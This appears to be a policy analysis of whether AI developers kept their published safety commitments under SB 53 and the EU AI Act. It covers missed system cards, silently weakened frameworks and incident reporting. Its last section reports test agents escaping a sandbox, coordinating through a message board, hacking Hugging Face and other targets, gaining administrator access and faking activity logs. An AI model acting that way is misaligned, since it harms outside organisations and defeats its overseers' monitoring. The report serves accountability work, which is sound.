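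Readers cannot check the disagreement for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

METR had also reviewed the February Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. In May, METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one, and advised readers to use the original because it covered the version of the report that METR first received.

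METR did not accuse Anthropic of breaking SB 53's ban on misleading statements, and a statement accurate to within a few hundredths would be hard to prosecute.

### Three other cases from 2026

Anthropic also disclosed in its August report a lapse that outsiders could hardly have found. In May 2025 it released its first models with filters that block them from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on its contractors' conversations with the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious thing in the report. Up to four months of the lapse fell after SB 53 took effect.

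The weakest case concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's policy required it to publish a discussion of any publicly deployed model "significantly more capable than any of the models covered" in its latest Risk Report. gentic.news, an AI news site, reports an allegation that Anthropic never published one, despite describing the model in those terms in the system card. The case depends on whether the model was "publicly deployed", since Anthropic at first offered it only to selected organisations.

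The last case is the Midas Project's allegation in September 2026 that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to.

### The fourteen cases

In the table, "on record" means anyone could confirm the shortfall from dates or documents, whether or not the company accepted it. "Disputed" means the company denied falling short, and "alleged" covers the remaining unsettled claims.

| When | Promise | What happened | Documented by | Status and reply | Legal duty then |
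|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to May 2024 | OpenAI: 20% of its computing power for Superalignment | Team reportedly never got close to that share | Kahn; Leike | Alleged; Altman agreed there was more to do | None |
| October 2024 | Anthropic: test every three months with proper techniques | Some tests late, others weak | Anthropic | Admitted | None |
| February 2025 | Seoul signatories: publish a framework | 6 of the original 16 did not | METR; The Midas Project | On record | None |
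| February 2025 | OpenAI: report on each significant model | Deep research card 23 days late | Publication dates | On record | None |
| March 2025 | Google: the same | Gemini 2.5 Pro card about three weeks late | TechCrunch; British parliamentarians | Disputed: release was "experimental" | None |
| April 2025 | OpenAI: the same | No card for GPT-4.1 | TechCrunch | Disputed: not a frontier model | None |
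| May 2025 | xAI: final framework within three months | More than three months late | The Midas Project | On record | None |
| July 2025 | xAI: report publicly on its models | Grok 4 card six weeks late | Rival companies' researchers | On record; adviser said xAI had run tests | None at release |
| May 2025 to April 2026 | Anthropic: filters against help with biological weapons | Filters off for contractors' chats | Anthropic; The Next Web | Admitted | EU AI Act from August 2025; possibly SB 53 from January 2026 |
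| February 2026 | OpenAI: safeguards for a High-rated model | GPT-5.3-Codex released without some of them | The Midas Project; Nolan | Disputed: wording ambiguous, safeguards not required | SB 53; EU AI Act |
| April 2026 | Anthropic: discuss how a much stronger model changes the risks | Reportedly no discussion of Mythos Preview | gentic.news | Alleged | Unclear, as the policy is voluntary |
| July 2026 | OpenAI: halt development at the Critical level | Models may have reached it | Nolan | Alleged; OpenAI did not answer | SB 53; EU AI Act |
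| August 2026 | Anthropic: assess its models' risks in regular reports | Public wording understated the acceleration | METR | Alleged; McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions | SB 53's ban on misleading statements |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: publish risk assessments | Reportedly not published | The Midas Project | Alleged | SB 53 |

### Promises kept in the same months

The same companies also published some cards on time, which a list of failures leaves out. In February 2025, the month of the late deep research card, OpenAI published a card with GPT-4.5 and Anthropic published one with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, but two days later it published one with o3 and o4-mini, which were stronger models.

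In February 2026, Anthropic promised a separate report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, due shortly after the model's launch, and delivered it. That month it also published its first Risk Report and wrote that it expected to issue a new one every three to six months. The report that METR criticised was the next one. It came out on 14 August, just inside that window, and ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

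Anthropic also continued outside testing. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, with ten business days of access and scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic printed METR's summary in the system card, and METR noted that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

### Counting by year

The counts below assign each case to the year in which the conduct ended. The 2026 column runs to 5 December.

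| Cases counted | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fourteen | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Without the disputed cases | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Only admitted or on record | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| All, with the Seoul deadline counted once per company | 0 | 2 | 11 | 6 |

Depending on the row, shortfalls held steady after SB 53, rose slightly or fell by three-quarters. Assigning cases to the year the conduct began would also change the yearly counts, to 1, 1, 7 and 5, because the Superalignment case would move to 2023 and Anthropic's filters to 2025. On that count, no admitted or plainly recorded shortfall began in 2026.

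The large fall in the third row mostly reflects a change in the kind of promise at issue. In 2025 the typical shortfall was a document that had not appeared by a certain date, which anyone could confirm. In 2026 the arguments were about whether a model had crossed a threshold, what a clause meant or what a company had left out. Outsiders can rarely settle such questions, so these cases stay alleged or disputed for a long time, and dropping them removes most of the 2026 cases. But keeping them all gives an allegation on a news site the same weight as an admission.

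The count also depends on how much companies disclose. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other problems that Anthropic reported in August. They include training that put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking, and a group of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Two more concerned training on examples of misbehaviour. If each of the four broke a promise, the 2026 total would rise from 6 to 10, entirely because Anthropic chose to publish them. Mowshowitz took the disclosures as a moderately good sign, because he would have expected mistakes at least as bad but not that Anthropic would make all of them public.

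The disclosures are also some evidence against the worry that the threat of fines would stop companies from admitting lapses. Anthropic reported the contractor lapse even though part of it happened while SB 53 was in force. But this is only one company, and it supported the law.

California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Not all of these incidents were broken promises, but a list of shortfalls built from public sources probably also misses many that occurred in testing.

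All six 2026 cases concern Anthropic or OpenAI, while the 2025 cases include Google and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI publish longer frameworks and more reports, which gives critics more to hold them to, so the 2026 list does not show that the other companies stopped falling short. Axios reported that xAI fell from fourth to seventh place in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth.

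### Counting by release

Anthropic and OpenAI made 14 major releases in 2025. OpenAI released o3-mini, deep research, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3 with o4-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Two of the 14, deep research and GPT-4.1, led to a case on the list.

Three of the 2026 cases (GPT-5.3-Codex, Mythos Preview and the unpublished risk assessments) arose from releases by these two companies. If the companies made 21 major releases in 2026, the rate matched that of 2025, and if they made fewer, it rose. But all three cases are disputed or alleged. Without disputed and alleged cases, the rate fell from one in 14 in 2025 to zero in 2026.

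Late and missing system cards are easier to compare because the question is the same in both years. The list has four in 2025 and none in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI published cards with at least five of their 2026 releases: Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. This is consistent with SB 53's requirements, but five releases are too few to show much. If each release still had a one-in-seven chance of a late or missing card, all five cards would be on time nearly half the time. With 21 releases, all the cards would be on time only about 4% of the time.

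The timing also weighs against crediting SB 53 with much of the improvement. All four late or missing cards were for releases between February and July 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI made seven of their 14 major releases from August to December that year, and all seven came with a card or an addendum to an earlier card. Google and xAI, which had both been late earlier in the year, published cards with Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 in November. The companies became more punctual before California could fine anyone. The cause could have been the EU duties that began in August, preparation for SB 53, which Newsom signed in September, or embarrassment over the spring's missing cards.

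## How safety frameworks changed when companies revised them

A company can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it first, and the fourteen cases do not include these rewrites. Seven developers have published at least two versions of their safety frameworks: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. They usually weakened the promises they changed, and they often did not point out the changes. Both practices began before SB 53 took effect, but the law may have affected which promises companies retained and which documents they put them in.

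### How Zhu measured silent revision

Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions, looking for each older commitment in the newer version and then for commitments that were new. This produced 710 entries, each recording whether the company kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or added the commitment, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section.

A change counts only if it is material under Zhu's six-part test, such as a narrower scope or a higher threshold. Rewording alone does not count. If a company drops an item from a list, the change is material if the list began with "including", because the list defined what the promise covered, but not if it began with "for example".

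The table shows a weakening of five of the six kinds, along with what the company told readers about it.

| Revision | Kind of change | Earlier version | Later version | Company's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, March 2025 | Scope | Covered models that match or exceed the frontier | Covers only models that exceed it | None; Meta kept the same version number |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Threshold | AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x" | The same, without a number | Said it had "sharpened" its thresholds |
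| xAI, August 2025 | Who must act | Outside testers attack the safeguards | No promise to use outside testers | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Strength | Will continue to give outside researchers and governments access | Outside evaluation where OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible | Changelog of twelve items omits it |
| Meta, April 2026 | Consequence | "Do not release" a high-risk model | "Deploy with mitigations" that lower the risk | Changelog states it |

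Meta's March 2025 edit also made its framework inconsistent with the Seoul commitments, which cover models that match the frontier as well as those that exceed it.

Zhu then compared each material change with the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. A change is announced if a reader of that account alone would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not the direction or substance of the change. It is silent if the account does not identify it at all. The silent revision rate comes in two forms:

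strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI's April 2025 revision, for example, contained 42 material changes, of which 18 were announced, 14 partially announced and 10 silent. Its strict rate, which counts both partially announced and silent changes, is 57%, and its lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 24%.

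Companies published accounts of eight of the twelve revisions, which together contain 392 material changes. The strict rate across those changes is 64% and the lenient rate is 30%. The difference comes from 134 changes where the company mentioned the general subject but didn't specify what had changed. Zhu found no account of the other four revisions, all by xAI, so they have no rate.

The 64% figure also leaves out most of the revisions that companies explained best. Anthropic has published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for five of its revisions. Zhu traced only one of them, from version 3.0 to version 3.1, and the redline showed all five material changes. Anthropic did not publish a redline for its biggest revision, version 3.0. It explained that revision in more than 14,000 words, but 58 of the 86 material changes were still silent under the strict measure. Across the eight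 revisions, explanations with more separate items tended to have lower silent rates, while longer explanations had only slightly lower rates than short ones. Eight revisions are too few to be sure of either pattern.

### Most changes to existing promises weakened them

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Zhu counted a change as a weakening even if it also strengthened the commitment in another respect. Without these mixed cases, the share is 70%.

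The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments. With those included, 230 changes weakened a commitment and roughly 250 strengthened or added one, so the frameworks did not simply shrink. But these counts treat all changes as equal, and a promise to publish another report does not make up for a lost promise to stop.

Companies were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. Under the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient measure, the figures were similar, at 33% and 30%. Companies therefore mentioned the subject of the change about equally often for both, but they were less likely to say that a promise had become weaker than that it had become stronger. Zhu does not conclude that they meant to hide anything, since changelog writers may simply be keen on the new features.

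### How far to trust the numbers

The study's biggest weakness is that Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped with the first pass, and Zhu settled disputed entries using Zhu's own rules. All the reliability checks also used Claude models, so they show that similar readers apply the rules in similar ways, but not that the rules or the readings are right. Anthropic is also one of the companies in the study. There is no sign that Claude's role helped Anthropic, since version 3.0 of its framework did slightly worse than average, but a human coder with no stake in the result would be reassuring.

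Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries. They scored 0.59 and 0.60 for agreement with Zhu's final codes on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced.

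When Zhu rechecked the disputed entries, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. The lenient rate therefore depends heavily on what counts as mentioning a change. Both rates are lower if a whole section of a framework counts as one unit, with a strict rate of 49% and a lenient rate of 20%. Nobody has measured other industries' policies in the same way, so we can't say whether AI companies are unusually quiet about their revisions.

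A weaker published framework does not always mean that a company's safety practices have weakened. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company might improve its internal practices while simplifying its public document, or do the reverse.

### Before and after SB 53

Zhu compared revisions before and after 1 January 2026 and found no sign that companies had become more open, even though SB 53 requires a justification for material changes within 30 days and the EU Code requires a changelog. The strict rate was 60% before that date (92 of 153 changes) and 67% after it (160 of 239). The share of changes that weakened a promise fell from 78% to 72%.

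But different companies revised their frameworks in the two periods. OpenAI did so in the earlier period, and Meta, Microsoft and Naver in the later one. Accounts of revisions in both periods exist only for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Zhu does not make the comparison below, which adds up the counts in Zhu's table for those two companies alone.

| Company | Silent changes before 2026 (strict) | Silent changes in 2026 (strict) |
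|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44 of 79 (56%) | 58 of 86 (67%) |
| Google DeepMind | 24 of 32 (75%) | 13 of 27 (48%) |
| Both | 68 of 111 (61%) | 71 of 113 (63%) |

Anthropic became less open and Google DeepMind became more open, so their combined openness hardly changed. The rise in Zhu's figures therefore came almost entirely from a change in which companies were revising their frameworks. The two companies' combined share of weakenings also hardly changed, from 80% in the earlier period to 82% in the later one.

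Even this comparison rests on one revision per company in each period. Google DeepMind's 2026 update made modest changes and itemised them, while Anthropic's was a complete overhaul explained in prose. Google DeepMind's earlier revision, on 22 September 2025, was not free of regulatory influence, since the EU's duties had begun seven weeks before and Newsom signed SB 53 a week later.

A bigger problem with Anthropic's figure is that Zhu traced the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic treats as voluntary, so SB 53's justification requirement may not apply to it. If so, Anthropic's rate could have risen even if the law was working as intended.

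xAI gives a more direct test of that duty. It replaced its framework on 30 June 2026, making 44 material changes, of which 24 weakened or removed a commitment. Zhu found no changelog, post or statement explaining them. If SB 53 covers xAI, and xAI published no justification that Zhu missed, this would be a shortfall under the law. Zhu does not accuse xAI of one.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

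OpenAI replaced the beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, more than eight months before SB 53 took effect. Of the 32 material changes to existing commitments, 30 weakened or removed a commitment. In the most controversial change, OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

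OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions for using the clause. The company must first rigorously confirm that a rival has done this, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to show that they are. OpenAI reasoned that a careless release elsewhere would raise risk worldwide and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve.

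These conditions are stricter than the headline version of the clause, but they give less protection than they seem to. OpenAI can easily be more protective than a rival that has almost no safeguards. Once a dangerous model is on the market, a second one may add little to the overall risk, so the condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet in the situation the clause is for. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

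In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said competitive pressure, not safety, drove the company's decisions. Other experts praised the new framework for its clearer categories and attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards.

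OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion, such as the use of AI to swing elections, as a risk to test for before release. It argued that the framework covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it could deal with persuasion through its usage rules and by watching for misuse. Oren Etzioni, who founded a nonprofit that fights AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake because the models were becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought it reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said more broadly that it would be troubling if companies dropped risks from their guidelines just as their models were getting closer to posing them.

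OpenAI listed both of these changes in its changelog but did not list a footnote about fine-tuned models, which are existing models with some extra training. Under the footnote, if the original model was below the High threshold, versions made from it will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to think their abilities have increased significantly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed the change and wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he also said he was happy overall to see the framework updated.

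The new wording became a problem in the 2026 dispute over whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. In the framework's table of rules for cyber ability, the column of required safeguards lists these safeguards for large-scale internal use, with no condition about autonomy, which fits the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI relied on the phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, from the next column, which describes the risk. The framework does not settle which column takes precedence.

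### How Anthropic's pause promise changed twice

By October 2024, Anthropic had already weakened its 2023 pause promise. Under version 2.0, if a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and two of its officers could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. In its changelog, Anthropic said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

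Anthropic could reasonably reply that temporary measures offering the same assurance are adequate safeguards. The policy also still promised a pause in some cases, including during training, if a new model proved as capable as one that already needed stronger security. Version 3.0 removed that promise too, and this time Anthropic disclosed the change.

Besides arguing that pausing alone would let less careful developers set the pace, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had proved much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Even a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such a trial ended. Second, Anthropic said that governments had moved slowly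 and had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company might not be able to implement some of the later safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, confirmed that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to declare a threshold crossed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he didn't think the company had made any unreasonable calls. He also argued that companies work harder towards goals that are difficult but achievable, just as a runner goes faster when trying for a personal best than for a world record.

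Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse for biological and chemical weapons without something very much like the old policy. That goal was demanding but possible. But he saw no plausible way to protect the model weights against state-backed attackers within about two years without pausing development or doing something nearly as drastic.

Critics mostly replied that a promise means little if the company can withdraw it when it becomes burdensome. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said that people had expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards, not to remove the if-then structure, and that some had made career decisions on that basis. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who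 had promised what, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the commitment was binding.

The argument about pressure is convincing, but it also supports a solution other than Anthropic's. If a company has a motive to misjudge its own models, someone else could judge them. Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a report covers a model that could dramatically accelerate research and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. Karnofsky explained that few organisations had both the expertise and the independence to do these reviews, and that committing to outside review later would put pressure on Anthropic to gain experience with it now. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could do more to help such organisations develop, for example by committing to work with them.

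Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay in an appendix to version 3.0. It applies to models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic promises to delay if it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, until it can match them. It has not promised to delay if a careless competitor is close behind. A pause would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage in that situation, which is also the one it gave as its reason for dropping the old promise.

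Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind tied its safeguards to its rivals' conduct. Its September 2025 framework allows it to consider how much risk its model adds to the risk competitors' models already pose. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

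### Voluntary policies and compliance documents

Anthropic published its rewritten voluntary policy less than ten weeks after its compliance document for SB 53, the Frontier Compliance Framework. In the new policy, Anthropic wrote that it did not want to expand the document "to address every obligation we face" and would use separate documents wherever the law required something more or different. The voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, for dangers such as threats to human existence, while the compliance framework uses SB 53's definition.

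Anthropic's compliance framework kept some risks that its voluntary policy dropped. Williams and Freund noted that version 3.0 of the voluntary policy removed, without explanation, nuclear and radiological risks and its references to cyber operations. When Anthropic announced the compliance framework, it listed cyber, nuclear and radiological threats among the risks covered. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes all three, so the law probably stopped Anthropic from abandoning these commitments altogether.

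Other promises became enforceable but vaguer. The old voluntary policy said Anthropic would develop plans for independent checks of its risk assessments, audits of a sample of its security controls, and regular test attacks by well-known experts. Zhu found the surviving version in the compliance framework, which says security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". California can fine Anthropic for never testing its controls, but would struggle to show that a particular test was too weak. Anthropic did not mention the move in its version 3.0 announcement.

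OpenAI seems to be moving in the same direction. It published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. Zhu classes it as a companion to the Preparedness Framework but does not compare the two. Having two frameworks matters to whether OpenAI should have halted development after the attack on Hugging Face, because the promise to halt is in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could argue that SB 53 binds it only to the newer document. The Attorney General could reply that a company that publishes a framework for managing severe risks must follow it, whatever its title.

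A good argument for having two documents is that the threat of fines gives a company a reason to promise less, and a separate voluntary policy lets it promise more. The danger is that the promises that are hardest to keep all end up in the voluntary policy, which the state can't enforce, while the enforceable document describes what the company would have done anyway.

### A legal minimum or a way around it

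The laws seem to have set a minimum for which documents companies publish and which risks they cover. Two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI issued a new version of its framework titled "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", which is close to the law's own term. According to Zhu's counts, companies added 121 commitments in the six revisions of 2026, compared with 52 in the six earlier ones. Meta added 57 of the 121, so most of the rise came from one company.

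Companies can also weaken their promises to match a legal minimum. Microsoft had promised to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, saying in its changelog that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the EU Code both require a review every year. This is the clearest case of a company weakening a promise and citing the law as the reason, though the promise was minor.

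xAI's revision of June 2026 may be another case. Its earlier framework had set a number: it would deploy a model only if the model lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. The new version replaced this with a general statement that xAI applies criteria for accepting "systemic risk", which is the EU's term. A regulator could have checked the old promise with a single test. xAI gave no reason for the change, so we can't tell whether the law prompted it or xAI simply wanted more freedom.

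The evidence that the laws led companies to drop or weaken their biggest promises is weaker. Karnofsky began arguing for the change to Anthropic's policy in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53. OpenAI added its clause about rivals before the law, and Anthropic had also first softened its pause commitment by then. The companies' stated reasons were mostly about competition, and about the same share of changes weakened the frameworks before 2026 as after. Fear of fines could still have influenced how Anthropic divided its promises between the two documents, but the company had enough reason to drop the pause without it.

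Anthropic argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. It dropped its own commitment to pause publicly, but in a document that the law may not cover. Even if SB 53 did cover that document, it would not have prevented the change, because Anthropic explained its reasons.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic's legal minimum has become stricter or looser. The company revised its compliance framework three times between March and July 2026, changing risk tiers or thresholds each time. Two of the revisions followed changes to its voluntary policy, the later one by 16 days, so the legally enforceable framework tends to follow the voluntary policy. Anthropic wrote in the changelog that the new thresholds "better reflect" or "better track" the dangers it has in mind, but did not explain whether a model would now cross them sooner or later. Readers could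 find out by comparing the versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three.

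## Incident reports, investigations and lawsuits

Comparing versions of a framework shows what a company plans to do in an emergency, but not what it does when one happens. SB 53 and the EU AI Act require developers to report serious incidents to officials. In 2026 the public learned that AI agents under test had broken into other organisations' computers, but so far the reports to officials have not been the main source of information about these break-ins. The public learned about them from a victim, the companies' own announcements, journalists, and subpoenas of a kind that California's Attorney General could have issued before SB 53 existed.

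### What officials have published

California does not appear to have published any figures on the incident reports it has received. The Office of Emergency Services' web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, explains how developers and members of the public can submit reports in confidence but gives no count. The office's first anonymised report is due by 1 January 2027. The Attorney General must begin publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports by the same date, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

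SB 53 exempts both companies' and employees' reports from public records requests, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. The state may share reports with the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security. CalMatters (2025) noted that lawmakers may receive redacted versions.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Pho's article in Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. She also said it was no secret that none of the frontier companies had met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed. If so, a company could have complied fully in 2026 and had nothing to report, and a total of zero in January would not show whether companies had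 obeyed the law.

A total above zero would also be hard to interpret. CalMatters expects the report to cover incidents submitted by both the public and developers, so the total could rise simply because more people had heard of the web page.

The EU AI Office does not appear to have published a count of incident reports either. Companies send their reports to the office rather than publishing them, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company reported on time, late or never.

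### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure their full ability, and kept the agents in an isolated environment. The agents escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for information that would help them do well on the test. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

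About 1,200 agents found a message board where agents left notes for each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. The California Attorney General says the attack lasted roughly two and a half days.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI had not yet connected the attack to its own testing, and it announced its involvement days later. California alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. A victim with weaker monitoring might never have noticed the intrusion, and then the public might not know about the case.

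OpenAI says it also informed law enforcement and other government authorities. It let in outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, who published a report in late August. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity as early as May. They also agreed not to study how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

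The report is therefore much more useful for understanding the agents than for judging whether OpenAI kept its promises, which depends mostly on what the company knew in May and June and how it responded. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Mission Local that this was still an open question. California alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.

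Anthropic later disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In late July, KQED pointed out that only OpenAI and Anthropic among frontier developers had disclosed containment failures, but that this did not mean Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others had had none. By early September, Meta had announced incidents too, and Reuters had linked OpenAI to an incident in May that the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website.

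### Why SB 53 did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Most parts of the law's definition of a critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and no account of the attack describes any of these.

The remaining clause, on deception, makes the case closer than Snow's answer suggests. The clause has an exception for tests designed to provoke deception, which KQED takes to cover OpenAI's test. But OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, and according to Mission Local, the agents faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could argue that the exception does not apply to deception the test was not designed to provoke.

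The state would still have a good reply, because the clause also requires the deception to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Agents searching for information about a test may not meet that standard. Mission Local does not report how the office dealt with this clause. A spokesperson said only that the law is not intended to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity problems to the state.

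Even if the law had covered the attack, the public would probably not have learned of it any sooner. OpenAI announced it publicly within days, and would have had 15 days after discovering it to file a confidential report. A broader reporting duty would have mattered more for the hijacked German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

### The lawsuit and the figure of 80

By early September, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation into the attack. Members of Congress were also demanding records from OpenAI, with little success, but Bonta's office could issue subpoenas. In its complaint, the state says OpenAI "recently admitted" to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that had not come out through any required report.

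On 16 November California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in the Superior Court in San Francisco. His announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public. According to the complaint, OpenAI gave assurances that its experiments were strictly controlled and constantly overseen, but kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable".

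The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including databases of widely used code, informational websites, foreign government databases holding health information, and OpenAI's own infrastructure, where the agents obtained administrator-level access. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If so, the state learned little about the 80 incidents beyond their number, even by subpoena. Some may have been as serious as the Hugging Face attack, and others may have ended within minutes on OpenAI's own machines.

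OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singled out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He said OpenAI took such misbehaviour seriously and would keep working with the Attorney General's office on industry-wide safety standards. The reply quoted in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) does not dispute the figure of 80.

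Pusateri has a point, since Anthropic and Meta have had similar incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But the state's complaint is about how OpenAI ran its tests and what it told people about them, and similar problems at other companies do not excuse a misleading assurance.

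### Old laws against new promises

The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. SB 53 does not appear in the caption or the opening paragraphs, and neither Barmann nor Johnson reports a claim under it.

A claim could still rely on SB 53 indirectly. The unfair competition law covers any "unlawful" business practice, and California courts let the state prove one by showing that a company broke another statute. The allegation that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" would fit SB 53's requirement to follow a published framework, which is also at issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. But the state would have to show that OpenAI broke its published framework, which may differ from its internal policies.

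SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, but the older nuisance law lets a court order a defendant to remove a danger, and Bonta is asking for such an order. However, a public nuisance must affect a considerable number of people. OpenAI could argue that its agents harmed only a few organisations and that the threat to power grids and hospitals, which the state also raises, has not materialised.

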